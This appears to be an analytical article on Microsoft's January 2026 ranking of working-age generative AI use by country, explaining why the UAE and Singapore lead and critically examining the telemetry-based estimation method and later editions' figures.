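# The UAE and Singapore at the top of Microsoft's January 2026 ranking of AI use by country

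## What Microsoft published in January 2026

On 8 January 2026 Microsoft published a ranking of 147 economies by the share of their working-age population that uses generative AI. Generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's own Copilot, produce text, images or code on request. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) came first at 64.0%, and Singapore came second at 60.9%. Norway was third, more than 14 percentage points behind Singapore. The estimate for the whole world was 16.3%.

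The ranking appeared in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), a short report subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide" that covers the second half of 2025. The "AI user share", which Microsoft's reports also call "AI diffusion", is the percentage of the working-age population who use generative AI. The working-age population is everyone aged 15 to 64, with or without a job. Microsoft estimates this share from usage data that Windows computers send back to the company (telemetry), then adjusts for people who have no PC or who use AI on a phone.

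### Who produced the figures

The report comes from the AI Economy Institute, which Microsoft launched in 2025 as a corporate "think tank", according to its *AIEI’s Inaugural cohort*. The institute is part of the company's AI for Good Lab, according to the staff description in Microsoft's *AI Economy Institute*, and the data come from the same lab. Five of the lab's researchers explain the method behind the ranking in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

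Microsoft collects the data, designed the measure and publishes the results. It also sells Copilot, one of the products it counts, and does business with the UAE, the country in first place. Ata's *UAE tops global rankings in AI adoption in the workplace*, an article for the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, mentions Microsoft's partnerships with the UAE government and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, as well as a new branch of the AI for Good Lab in Abu Dhabi. None of this shows that anyone manipulated the numbers, and Microsoft's home market, the United States, ranks only 24th. But outsiders can check only part of the work, because Microsoft publishes the country estimates online and keeps the underlying telemetry private.

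### Points and per cent

Microsoft put worldwide AI use at 15.1% in the first half of 2025 and 16.3% in the second. That is a rise of 1.2 percentage points, or about 8% relative to the first half.

The UAE went from 59.4% to 64.0% over the same months. (Microsoft gives the change as 4.6 points in one table and 4.5 in another, presumably because of rounding.) The UAE's gain was nearly four times the world's in percentage points, but relative to their starting levels, both grew by roughly 8%. Singapore grew more slowly by both measures, from 58.6% to 60.9%, so the UAE's lead over it widened from 0.8 points to 3.1.

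Microsoft divides the world into a "Global North" and a "Global South", its labels for broadly richer and broadly poorer groups of countries, and the report's main message is that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North. This is true in percentage points. The North rose 1.8 points, from 22.9% to 24.7%, while the South rose 1.0 point, from 13.1% to 14.1%. Relative to its starting level, though, each group grew by about 8%. The gap between them widened from 9.8 to 10.6 points, mostly because the same rate of growth adds more points to a higher starting level.

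Journalists have also confused percentage points with percent. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on a later edition, reports that worldwide use grew "1%" in a quarter when it rose from 17.8% to 18.8%. That is an increase of one percentage point, or nearly 6%.

### People aged 15 to 64, not everyone

The 64.0% figure for the UAE is a share of the working-age population, not of all residents, though Microsoft's wording can obscure this. The January report defines its measure as the share of "people worldwide" who used a generative AI product during the period. It says that "roughly one in six people worldwide" now use such tools, and gives 16.3% as a share of "the world's population". But it gives the figures for the UAE, the United States and the Global North as shares of "the working age population".

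These definitions cannot all be right. In the technical paper, Misra and colleagues calculate the number of users by multiplying the AI user share by the number of people aged 15 to 64, so the share refers to that age group. Microsoft's later *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) adds "between ages of 15 and 64" to the definition and describes the same 16.3% as a share of the world's working-age population. In places it still omits the age range, as in "27.5 percent of the population in the Global North".

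In an imaginary country of 10 million people, 7 million of them aged 15 to 64, an AI user share of 64% in that age group would mean about 4.5 million users, or 45% of the population. Roughly 65% of the world's people are of working age, so the global figure of 16.3% of that group comes to between 10% and 11% of all people, which is closer to one in nine than one in six. The true share must be higher because some children and some people over 64 also use chatbots, but it can't be calculated from Microsoft's data.

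A number in the first edition of the series may show the same confusion. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), the post that introduced that edition, said that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in less than three years. The 15.1% rate for early 2025 gives about 800 million users when applied to the working-age population, as the technical paper prescribes, but about 1.2 billion when applied to the whole world population. The match could be a coincidence. The 1.2 billion may be a separate running total of everyone who has ever tried an AI tool, which would exceed the number who used one in a given half-year.

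The choice of ages is defensible. The World Bank and the International Labour Organization use 15 to 64 as their standard band, which makes countries easier to compare. The telemetry comes from PCs and tablets, which children and older people use less. Older people also use AI less. Misra and colleagues cite findings from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that 23% of US adults had used ChatGPT but only 6% of those aged 65 and over. However, the paper describes no step that removes users outside the age band from the telemetry, so a 13-year-old or a 70-year-old with a Windows computer can affect the percentage.

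### Any use, not daily use at work

Other readers have overstated the figure by treating it as a measure of daily use. Writing about the first edition, Ata reported that 59.4% of the UAE's working-age population "uses AI tools daily", under a headline about AI adoption in the workplace. Nearly a year later, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, still described the measure as how many people "use AI daily".

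Microsoft counts a person as a user if they used a generative AI product during the period. Misra and colleagues detect this through visits to particular AI websites, and they describe no minimum number of visits. A person who asked ChatGPT for a recipe once in the autumn therefore counts as a user, as does a programmer who has Claude open all day.

A detail in the technical paper may have encouraged the "daily" reading. The researchers include only people with at least 90 minutes of usage in a month, which they note in brackets is 3 minutes a day. This threshold applies to any use of the device, not just AI use. It is meant to exclude people who barely touch their computer, since they would show little AI use on it (they may do most of their browsing on a phone) and would lower the estimate. Somebody who spends 90 minutes a month on a PC and none of it on AI passes the filter and counts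 as a non-user.

Daily use in the UAE must be lower than 64.0%, because some people use AI only occasionally. The published estimates don't show how much lower, and there is no sound way to calculate daily use from them.

Microsoft's ranking covers working-age people whether or not they have jobs. The population includes students, the unemployed, parents at home and people who retired at 60, but excludes a 66-year-old who still works. The paper notes that people typically use PCs and tablets for work or other productive tasks, which is probably true, but the method doesn't distinguish between visiting an AI site to write a contract and visiting one to write a birthday poem. Figures on AI in business often count companies rather than people. The paper cites a McKinsey survey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of the business, at a time when Microsoft's estimate for individuals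 worldwide was 15%.

Ata also wrote that the report "surveyed" AI use across more than 30 countries. If that means an opinion survey, it is wrong, because nobody was asked any questions. The number is also too low, since the technical paper covers 147 economies. It may have come from the paper's main table, which lists only the top 30.

### Four editions in a year

The January report is the second in a series that had reached four editions by the autumn of 2026. Microsoft released the first, the *AI Diffusion Report*, in November 2025, with estimates for the first half of that year. It had three indexes, which covered AI use, where developers build the most advanced models, and where the computing infrastructure is. Of these, the January edition kept only the index of AI use.

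The third edition covered the first quarter of 2026 and is dated 7 May on its web version, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Index* (2026). The fourth followed on 21 September and covered the second quarter. The UAE and Singapore have held the top two places throughout, with shares of 73.3% and 64.3% in the September edition, according to a news story by the Thai agency InfoQuest (2026). On 28 May Microsoft also published a separate study of the United States with county-level estimates, which it announced in *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026).

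News stories that put the UAE's figure at 59.4%, 64.0%, 70.1% or 73.3% may all be quoting Microsoft correctly, but from different editions. The first two figures are especially easy to confuse because both describe 2025 and were published two months apart. Microsoft switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures after January, so a three-point gain in one edition may not mean the same rate of growth as a three-point gain in another.

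### Microsoft's explanation of the lead

Microsoft says the UAE, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France and Spain "continue to lead" because they invested early in digital infrastructure, in teaching people to use AI and in government use of AI.

Microsoft doesn't use the word "because", but its causal claim is fairly clear. It expands on the claim for the UAE with a passage on government policy that begins with the appointment of a minister for AI in 2017. Its only explanation for Singapore's second place is the country's inclusion in that list of six. Microsoft also doesn't compare the ranking with any measure of the three kinds of investment, so it is unclear whether the countries further down invested later, invested less, or did much the same and got a different result.

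## How Microsoft estimates the share of people using AI

Microsoft can see which websites many Windows computers visit. It can't see most phones, or Macs, or computers whose owners refuse to send it data, so much of the work behind the 64.0% consists of guessing, in an orderly way, what happens on those. The basic formula that Misra and colleagues give has three parts:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of the population with a PC or tablet × mobile scaling factor

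Of the formula's inputs, only the share of Microsoft users who use AI is based on observed AI use. The device figure scales that share down to account for people without a computer, and the mobile factor scales the result up to account for people who use AI on a phone. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, a version of the paper dated September 2025, two months before the first edition of the ranking, contains the same formula.

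### Visits to 19 AI services

Microsoft uses telemetry from "over 1 billion Windows devices", a figure from its first edition that Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) quotes. The researchers look in this data for visits to 19 named services. Ten are American: ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, Meta.ai, Perplexity, Character.ai, the image generator Midjourney and the school tutor Khanmigo. Four are Chinese (DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot, Tongyi Qianwen and Xiaowei), three are Russian (Alice, GigaChat and the NanoSemantics assistant), one is French (Mistral) and one is South Korean (CLOVA X).

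Microsoft's list of AI services omits Doubao, the popular chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, which must lower China's figure. It also omits Google Search, so a person whose only contact with generative AI is the summary above the search results doesn't count as a user. *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), a page on the statistics site Our World in Data that republishes Microsoft's numbers, confirms that a single visit to a listed service is enough to count someone as a user.

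Microsoft then applies a filter of 90 minutes of activity a month, which counts all activity and not just AI use. AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility*, a blog post that criticizes the ranking on several grounds, misreads this as 90 minutes on AI services and objects that the definition of AI use is too narrow.

In practice the filter raises the estimate. Suppose 100 people in a town have PCs. Eighty of them pass the 90-minute test, and 32 of those 80, or 40%, use AI. Only two of the 20 light users use AI on their PCs, so the share for the whole town is 34%. But the formula applies the 40% to everyone with a device, because the device count has no such filter. This is reasonable if the 20 light users do most of their browsing on another machine and use AI there as often as their neighbours, but the estimate is too high if they just don't use computers much.

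### Countries where few people share their data

Windows users can decline to send diagnostic data. In many countries most of them agree to send it, and there the researchers take the observed share as it is. Elsewhere, "particularly in parts of Europe", the vast majority refuse. For any country whose opt-in rate is below the global average, the researchers mix the country's own figure with the figure for the world:

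adjusted share = *w* × country's raw share + (1 − *w*) × global average share

The weight *w* is the country's opt-in rate divided by the global average opt-in rate. Suppose 40% of a country's observed users use AI and the global average is 20%. If the country's opt-in rate is half the average, *w* is 0.5 and the adjusted share is half of 40% plus half of 20%, or 30%. If its opt-in rate is a quarter of the average, the adjusted share is 25%. If its opt-in rate is at or above the average, the share stays at 40%.

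The researchers blend in the world average to steady estimates from sparse data and to avoid reading too much into "noisy or unrepresentative samples". The formula deals with noise better than with unrepresentative samples. In a large European country where most people refuse to share data, Microsoft still gets data from a great many computers, so chance variation should be small. But the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Blending with the world average fixes this only if the refusers resemble the average Microsoft user worldwide, and it's hard to see why a German who turns off diagnostics should use AI at the global rate instead of something like the German one.

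This step matters for the lead of the UAE and Singapore. If people in a rich country use AI more than the world average, a low opt-in rate lowers the country's estimate, and no rule raises it again. For example, suppose two countries each have a raw share of 40%, a computer for every person, and equal phone and desktop traffic. If one has a high opt-in rate and the other has half the average rate, the calculation described below gives them AI user shares of 64% and 51%. That 13-point difference comes entirely from privacy settings and is nearly as large as the 14.5-point gap between Singapore and Norway in the January ranking.

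Microsoft doesn't publish opt-in rates, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened. Norway's rate could be high, in which case Microsoft left its figure unadjusted. But readers would learn more about how far the UAE and Singapore are ahead of Europe from a table of opt-in rates than from usage figures with another decimal place.

### How many people have a computer

The next step estimates how common PCs and tablets are. The researchers count the Windows devices active in a country each month, then divide by Windows' share of the PC and tablet market, which they take from the web-analytics company StatCounter. That gives an estimate of all PCs and tablets, including Macs and iPads. Dividing by the working-age population gives the device ratio:

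device ratio = (active Windows devices ÷ Windows' market share) ÷ working-age population

A country with 3 million active Windows devices and a Windows market share of 60% would have 5 million devices in total. If 10 million people there are of working age, its ratio of devices to working-age people is 0.5.

The ratio counts machines, and many people have both a work laptop and one at home, so it can exceed 1. The researchers therefore rescale it:

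device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

The 90th percentile is the value that a tenth of countries exceed. Suppose the lowest ratio in the world is 0.05 and the 90th percentile is 0.95. These numbers are invented because Microsoft doesn't publish the real ones. A country with a ratio of 0.5 gets 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05), or 0.55, and the formula treats 55% of its working-age people as having a computer.

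The factor is used in place of the share of the population with a PC or tablet, but it measures where a country lies between the worst-equipped country and the one at the 90th percentile. The worst-equipped country gets 0.1 even if only 3% of its people have a computer, because the researchers added a constant to avoid unrealistically low estimates for poor countries. A country at the 90th percentile gets 1, whatever share of its people own a PC or tablet. Because the scale is relative, a country's factor can fall when other countries buy more laptops.

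Misra and colleagues refer to a "90th percentile cap", but in the printed formula the factor can exceed 1 for countries with the highest device ratios. With the same invented numbers, a country with 1.2 devices per working-age person would get a factor of 1.25. If 32% of its observed users used AI, its estimated desktop share would be 40%. The researchers don't specify whether they limited such values to 1 in their code or whether "cap" only means that they divided by the 90th percentile instead of the maximum.

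Leaving the factor for devices per person uncapped would make little difference for Romania or Brazil, but it could make a large difference for the UAE and Singapore. Both are rich and may well be in the top tenth of countries for devices per person. An undercount of residents would also raise that ratio. An uncapped factor would widen an existing lead but would not create one.

### Adding phones

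Up to this point the estimate covers AI use on PCs and tablets only. For phones Microsoft has no comparable telemetry and borrows again from StatCounter, which publishes how each country's web traffic splits between mobile and desktop. Dividing mobile traffic by desktop traffic gives the mobile ratio, and then:

phone share = mobile ratio × desktop share

If a country's phones and computers generate equal amounts of web traffic, the ratio is 1, and the researchers assume that as many people use AI on phones as on computers.

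This assumes that AI use divides between phone and desktop in the same proportion as internet use in general, and that people behave similarly enough on both kinds of device, with the relationship staying stable. Misra and colleagues state both assumptions and concede that they are "difficult to validate". The first could be wrong in either direction. People browse news and shopping sites on their phones but mostly use desktops for long documents and code, where chatbots are useful, which would make the ratio too high. But much chatbot use on phones happens in apps, which website traffic doesn't capture, and that would make the ratio too low. Which error is larger may well differ by country.

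The mobile ratio also doesn't show how many people use each device, because it measures traffic. The ratio is 1 in a country where everyone opens ten pages a day on a laptop and ten on a phone. It is also 1 in a country where half the people use only laptops and the other half use only phones. Counting phone users should add no AI users in the first country but double the number in the second.

To limit the effect of extreme values, the researchers replace a country's mobile ratio with the regional average if it is more than 1.8 times that average. They chose 1.8 because it corresponds to roughly the 90th percentile of countries. They leave unusually low ratios unchanged. The cutoff can make a country's estimate drop abruptly. Suppose the regional average is 1 and a country's desktop share is 20%. After the correction for overlap, its estimate would be 48.6% with a mobile ratio of 1.79 but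 36% with a ratio of 1.81, so a tiny increase in phone traffic would lower the estimate by more than 12 points.

The published formula also doesn't cap the phone share at 100%. It multiplies the desktop share by a rough ratio rather than counting phone users, so a desktop share of 40% and a mobile ratio of 2.6 would give a phone share of 104%. This probably never happens, because the countries with very high mobile ratios are mostly poorer ones with small desktop shares.

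### Subtracting people who use AI on both

Someone who uses ChatGPT on a laptop and on a phone should count once. The researchers correct for this by assuming that the two habits are statistically independent, meaning that a person who uses AI on a computer is neither more nor less likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. Under independence the overlap is the product of the two shares:

AI user share = desktop share + phone share − (desktop share × phone share)

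The following example is illustrative, since Microsoft does not publish the inputs for the UAE or any other country. If the desktop share is 40% and the mobile ratio is 1, the phone share is also 40%. The overlap is 40% of 40%, or 16%. The result is 40 + 40 − 16 = 64%, which happens to be the UAE's figure in January 2026. (In terms of the basic formula, the "mobile scaling factor" here is 1.6.)

If the mobile ratio is lowered to 0.87 and nothing else changes, the phone share becomes 34.8%, the overlap 13.9%, and the result 60.9%, which is Singapore's figure. An error of 0.13 in this one borrowed number could therefore account for the UAE's entire lead over Singapore. A small error in the desktop share has the same effect, since a desktop share of 37.5% with a mobile ratio of 1 also gives 60.9%.

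The overlap matters much more than either. The combined share would be 40% if everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, and 80% if no one used both. The table keeps the desktop share at 40% and varies the rest.

| Mobile ratio | Phone share | Result if every possible person uses both | Result under Microsoft's assumption | Result if nobody uses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
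| 0.87 | 34.8% | 40.0% | 60.9% | 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| 1.2 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 68.8% | 88.0% |

The assumption of independence is plainly wrong here. In a footnote, Misra and colleagues call it a "methodological simplification" and write that the true overlap is probably larger than their estimate, and that this could lead to a "slight overestimation" of the final share.

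Assuming only a slight overlap between desktop and phone users is optimistic, because people who find a chatbot useful at their desk tend to install it on their phone. If three quarters of the desktop users in the example did so, the overlap would be 30% and the AI user share 50%, which is 14 points below the kind of figure Microsoft published. This shows how far one reasonable change can move the estimate. It doesn't make 50% a better estimate for the UAE, since the true overlap might be smaller and Microsoft's other errors might have the opposite effect.

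The order of countries is more reliable than the levels, because the same assumption about overlap applies to every country and correcting it would lower Norway's figure as well as the UAE's. With a mobile ratio of 1, Norway's 46.4% corresponds to a desktop share of about 27%. If the overlap were complete in both countries, the UAE would have 40% and Norway 27%. A plausible error in the mobile ratio alone would not close the gap either, since the ratio in the UAE example would have to fall from 1 to about 0.27. One modest error of this sort would not erase the UAE's lead over Norway, but a generous device factor for the UAE combined with a low opt-in rate for Norway might. The UAE's lead over Singapore in the January edition is within the range of ordinary error, and Microsoft publishes no margin of error for either country.

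Changes over time have the same weakness. Misra and colleagues defend the phone adjustment by noting that it doesn't affect the underlying desktop trends, but the rankings don't show those trends. In the example, if the desktop share stayed at 40% and the mobile ratio rose from 0.81 to 1, the AI user share would rise from 59.4% to 64.0%. That is exactly the UAE's gain between the first and second halves of 2025, with no change in what Microsoft observed on computers. The researchers don't say whether they update the ratio for each edition or hold it constant.

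### Which months and which countries

To smooth out seasonal swings, such as school holidays, the researchers pooled data "going back to late 2024" for the paper's main figures. Pooling makes comparisons between countries steadier, but it lowers the figures for countries where use is rising fast. The clearest case is China, whose share rose from 8% to 20% by the researchers' three-month average after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025. The main table, which uses the longer window, has China at 15.4%. Later editions put it at 16.3% and 16.4%, still below the 20% it had supposedly reached by mid-2025, and Microsoft doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

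A country gets its own estimate only if Microsoft receives enough monthly traffic from it and at least 2 million people live there. Where possible, Microsoft groups countries that fall short with their neighbours and gives each the group's average. The East Africa group, for example, includes Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. Of the 147 economies in the ranking, 111 have their own estimates and 36 have a group's. Our World in Data explains that this is why several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. All 36 are near the bottom of the ranking, so the grouping doesn't affect the UAE or Singapore.

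The population minimum affects the top of the ranking by excluding small, well-connected countries that might have competed for the top places, such as Luxembourg, Iceland, Malta, Estonia and Bahrain. French Guiana, with about 300,000 people, is included because it could share an estimate with Guyana, Suriname and Venezuela. Hong Kong is also missing, although it has more than 7 million people and would be an obvious comparison for Singapore. The country ranked first is therefore first only among the places Microsoft lists.

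Some of the country-specific estimates rest on little data. Misra and colleagues say that telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and "partly China", and that the figures there may be incomplete. AIport objects that they concede this but still draw global conclusions without a meaningful correction. That criticism is fair for those three countries, but less so for the method as a whole, which consists largely of corrections.

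AIport also argues that Microsoft's data record some domestic activity abroad, which makes local use look lower than it is. If so, use in some other country looks higher than it is. For example, someone in China who reaches ChatGPT through a server in Singapore might appear in the logs as a user in Singapore, and because Singapore has only about 6 million people, a small number of such cases could noticeably raise its estimate. This is only a possibility, because Microsoft's researchers don't explain how they assign a device to a country, and using the owner's Windows settings would avoid this error.

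### What the researchers claim for the method, and what they concede

Misra and colleagues make three main arguments for their approach. It relies on what people do rather than what they tell pollsters. It applies the same procedure to rich and poor countries, whereas good surveys are scarce outside the United States and some well-known AI indexes leave out most poor countries. It can also detect a product launch within weeks or even days.

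Each of these arguments has some merit, since people do misremember which tools they have used, and surveys in different countries ask different questions. But Microsoft observes only desktop use. In the example that yields 64%, 24 of the 64 percentage points represent people who use AI only on a phone, none of whom Microsoft has observed. Using one procedure everywhere also doesn't make the errors uniform, because the procedure adjusts the figures more for countries with low opt-in rates or unusual phone habits. The main example of the method's speed is the surge in China after DeepSeek's launch, but China is one of the three countries where the researchers warn that the data are sparse.

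The researchers also check their estimates against outside data. Searches for "ChatGPT" make up an unusually large share of Google searches in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, and the researchers take this as support for their finding that people in many developing countries are keen on AI once they get online. The support is patchy, because two of the five countries are below average in AI use among people with internet access. The researchers' own table gives Sri Lanka an AI user share of 6.2%, or 12% of people with internet access, and Peru 16% of people with internet access, while the average for most countries by that measure is 20%. (The footnote for the check links to a single day of searches for "chatgp", without the final t, which may just be a slip in the footnote.) Search data from these five countries is also little help in judging the estimates for the UAE and Singapore.

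The main limitation the researchers acknowledge is that the data start with Microsoft's customers on desktop machines, and the method assumes that everyone else behaves like them. An architect with a Mac and an iPhone doesn't appear in the telemetry, so the formula assumes that she has a Windows user's habits. The researchers suggest that future versions could include figures from companies that track mobile apps and website visits, such as Sensor Tower and Similarweb. That would replace the mobile ratio with something closer to a direct measurement, and would probably improve the estimate more than any other change.

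### Changes to the method in 2026

Microsoft's published description of its method has hardly changed between editions. The January and May editions both cite the same technical paper and describe the adjustments in the same words. The May edition also reprints the 2025 figures without revising them, which is consistent with an unchanged method. The September edition still covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost, and people aged 15 to 64, according to InfoQuest.

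The January and May editions both list "internet penetration" among the things that Microsoft adjusts for, but the technical paper includes no such step. The paper uses internet access only to calculate a separate figure, the share of AI users among people who are online. Its formulas for the main figure deal with devices and phone traffic. "Internet penetration" may be a loose summary of the device and phone adjustments, or there may be a step that nobody has written up.

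Microsoft must have shortened the time window it averages over in the newer editions. The UAE's figure rose from 64.0% at the end of 2025 to 70.1% in the first quarter of 2026. If Microsoft were still averaging everything since late 2024, the three new months would have had to average around 100% to raise the figure that much. The new window may be the three-month average that appears in Microsoft's chart for Japan in the May edition, but neither edition gives the length.

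Microsoft's definition counts anyone who used AI "during the reported period", and that period shrank from six months to three. It would be useful to know how Microsoft combines the data within each period. Someone who tries a chatbot twice a year is more likely to appear in six months of data than in three. If Microsoft counts everyone who appears at least once, the shorter period should have lowered the figures, and real growth in early 2026 was faster than the published figures show. If it averages monthly shares, the shorter period made little difference to the level, but the figures from the second quarter of 2026 reflect a country's recent habits much more closely than those in the original paper do.

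## The full country ranking and how it has moved

The UAE and Singapore are far ahead of every other country in Microsoft's January ranking. The table shows the top ten for the second half of 2025, with their shares in the first half of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026. Most of the figures for April to June 2026 come from *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. It gives no figures for Spain, New Zealand, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom.

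| Rank, second half of 2025 | Country | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| 2 | Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| 3 | Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| 4 | Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| 5 | France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| 6 | Spain | 39.7% | 41.8% | 44.2% | – |
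| 7 | New Zealand | 37.6% | 40.5% | 43.0% | – |
| 8 | Netherlands | 36.3% | 38.9% | 42.1% | – |
| 9 | United Kingdom | 36.4% | 38.9% | 42.2% | – |
| 10 | Qatar | 35.7% | 38.3% | 41.8% | 43.5% |

In the January ranking, Singapore is 14.5 percentage points ahead of Norway. Below Norway, no country is more than 2.2 points ahead of the next. A share 14.5 points below Norway's would be 31.9%, between Sweden in 16th place and Austria in 17th.

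### From Norway to Cambodia

European countries take six of the top ten places and 12 of the top 20. The others in the top 20, apart from the two leaders, are New Zealand, Qatar, Australia, Israel, Canada and South Korea. The rest of Europe is spread over much of the list. Germany is 21st with 28.6%, Italy has 27.8%, Portugal 24.2%, Greece 19.1%, Romania 16.2% and Ukraine 9.0%.

AI use differs widely even between similar neighbours. It is 46.4% in Norway, 33.3% in Sweden, 28.7% in Denmark and 27.3% in Finland. The gap between Norway and Denmark is wider than the one between Singapore and Norway, and Microsoft doesn't explain it. Danes may really use AI much less than Norwegians, but part of the difference could come from the adjustment for countries where few people share their data.

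The UAE and Singapore are also far ahead of other countries in their regions. In the Gulf, Qatar has 38.3%, Saudi Arabia 26.2%, Oman 24.2% and Kuwait 19.1%. The UAE's share is more than three times Kuwait's. In Southeast Asia, Vietnam has 23.5%, Malaysia 19.7%, Indonesia 12.7% and Thailand 10.7%. Singapore's share is about three times that of neighbouring Malaysia. Cambodia has 5.1%, the lowest of the 147 economies.

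The United States is 24th with 28.3%. Japan has 19.1%, the same as Greece and Kuwait. Brazil has 17.1%, China 16.3%, India 15.7% and Russia 8.0%. Of the world's ten most populous countries, only the United States is above 20%. The most populous countries in the top 20 are France and the United Kingdom, with around 70 million people each.

Seven economies have shares of 40% or more, 11 are in the thirties, 29 are in the twenties, 45 are between 10% and 20%, and 55 are below 10%. The median country has 13.4%. The world figure is higher, at 16.3%, but it is an average over people rather than countries. Sixty economies are above the world figure, and China matches it.

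A country can have far more users than one ranked above it. India is 64th, but 15.7% of its close to a billion working-age people is about 150 million users. The UAE has only about 11 million inhabitants in total.

### Small gaps and shared figures

In the second half of 2025, Denmark (28.7%), Germany (28.6%), Poland (28.5%), Taiwan (28.4%) and the United States (28.3%) ranked 20th to 24th. Another half a percentage point would have lifted the United States to 20th. The assumptions behind the estimates can easily shift a country's figure by several points, so the order of these five is almost meaningless.

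Microsoft draws attention to changes in the American rank. It wrote in January that the United States "fell from 23rd to 24th place", although the American share rose by about two percentage points over the same period, more than the world's. The United States lost a place because South Korea overtook it and six other countries. In its May edition, Microsoft wrote that the United States "finally started to move up", to 21st. It had passed Denmark, Germany and Poland, by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points respectively.

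In the September edition, AI use in the United States rose from 31.3% to 33.0%, a gain of 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the world that quarter. The country's rank stayed at 21st, however, and MediaPost ran a headline that it had stalled.

Saudi Arabia made the biggest climb in that edition, from 30th to 25th, as its rate of AI use rose from 29.4% to 31.4%. The gap was small to begin with, since a quarter earlier it had been only 0.8 points behind Italy in 25th place.

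Countries sometimes swap places without any change in their figures. In the January report, the Netherlands "passed the United Kingdom" in the second half of 2025 and ranks eighth, with the United Kingdom ninth, both at 38.9%. The May report gives the same figures for that period but reverses the order. Presumably Microsoft sorted by unrounded figures in only one of the reports, or broke the tie differently.

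Lower in the ranking, many countries share a group estimate. Twelve West African countries all have 9.3%: Benin, Burkina Faso, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Mauritania, Niger, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. Microsoft lists them alphabetically, so Benin appears 97th and Togo 108th. Eight East African countries share 6.8% and five Central African countries share 7.8%. Angola, Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique have 9.7%, Venezuela and its three eastern neighbours have 9.0%, and Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan have 5.6%.

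These groups make up 36 of the 55 economies below 10%. They include Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each with more than 100 million people. Microsoft's figures therefore can't show whether Nigerians use AI more than people in Niger do, or whether Ghana is catching up with South Africa, which has its own estimate of 21.1%.

At the top of the ranking the problem is missing countries. Some of the places that Microsoft leaves out, such as Luxembourg, Iceland and Hong Kong, might have landed between Norway and Singapore, so the 14.5-point drop could be narrower in a complete ranking. (Cyprus, Latvia, Yemen and North Korea are missing too.)

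Singapore is also a single city, while most of the countries below it include rural areas. AI use may well be higher in greater Oslo or Paris than in Norway or France as a whole, but the ranking has no figures for either city.

### Global North and Global South

The gap in AI use between Microsoft's Global North and Global South has grown in every edition, from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026.

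| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The ratio in the last column has hardly moved, so in relative terms the South is neither catching up nor falling much further behind. A person of working age in the North was about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as one in the South in early 2025, and about 1.8 times as likely a year later. The North clearly grew faster by both measures only in the early months of 2026, when its share rose by 11% from the previous half-year and the South's rose by 9%. In the following quarter both grew by about 5%.

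Neither the January nor the May report defines the two groups, lists their members, or states where the UAE and Singapore belong. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, classes both countries as developing, along with most of Asia. But both are richer than much of Europe, so a division by income would put them in the North.

In the second half of 2025, the world average was 2.2 points above the South's, and the North's was 10.6 points above the South's. These averages imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people, or roughly a billion. China alone has nearly that many, so it is almost certainly in the South. The UAE and Singapore have only about 13 million working-age people between them, and moving both from one group to the other would change the gap by about half a point. Their placement therefore matters little for the averages. It matters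 more for Microsoft's account of the divide, because if Microsoft counts them in the South, the two countries with the highest AI use belong to the group that is supposedly lagging.

Microsoft attributes the gap to limited electricity, internet access and digital skills in the South, and Al Bayan reports the same explanation from the September edition. According to the May edition, 98.1% of people in the North have electricity and 90.1% use the internet, compared with 88.9% and 65.7% in the South. The figures for digital skills are 70.1% in the North and 48.2% in the South.

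About 31% of internet users in the North used AI in early 2026, compared with 23% in the South. These estimates divide each group's AI share by its share of internet users, and they are rough because the internet figures are not limited to people aged 15 to 64. The North's rate is 1.3 times the South's among internet users, compared with 1.8 times overall. Internet access therefore seems to account for a large part of the difference, but people in the South who are online still use AI less.

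### Where people use DeepSeek

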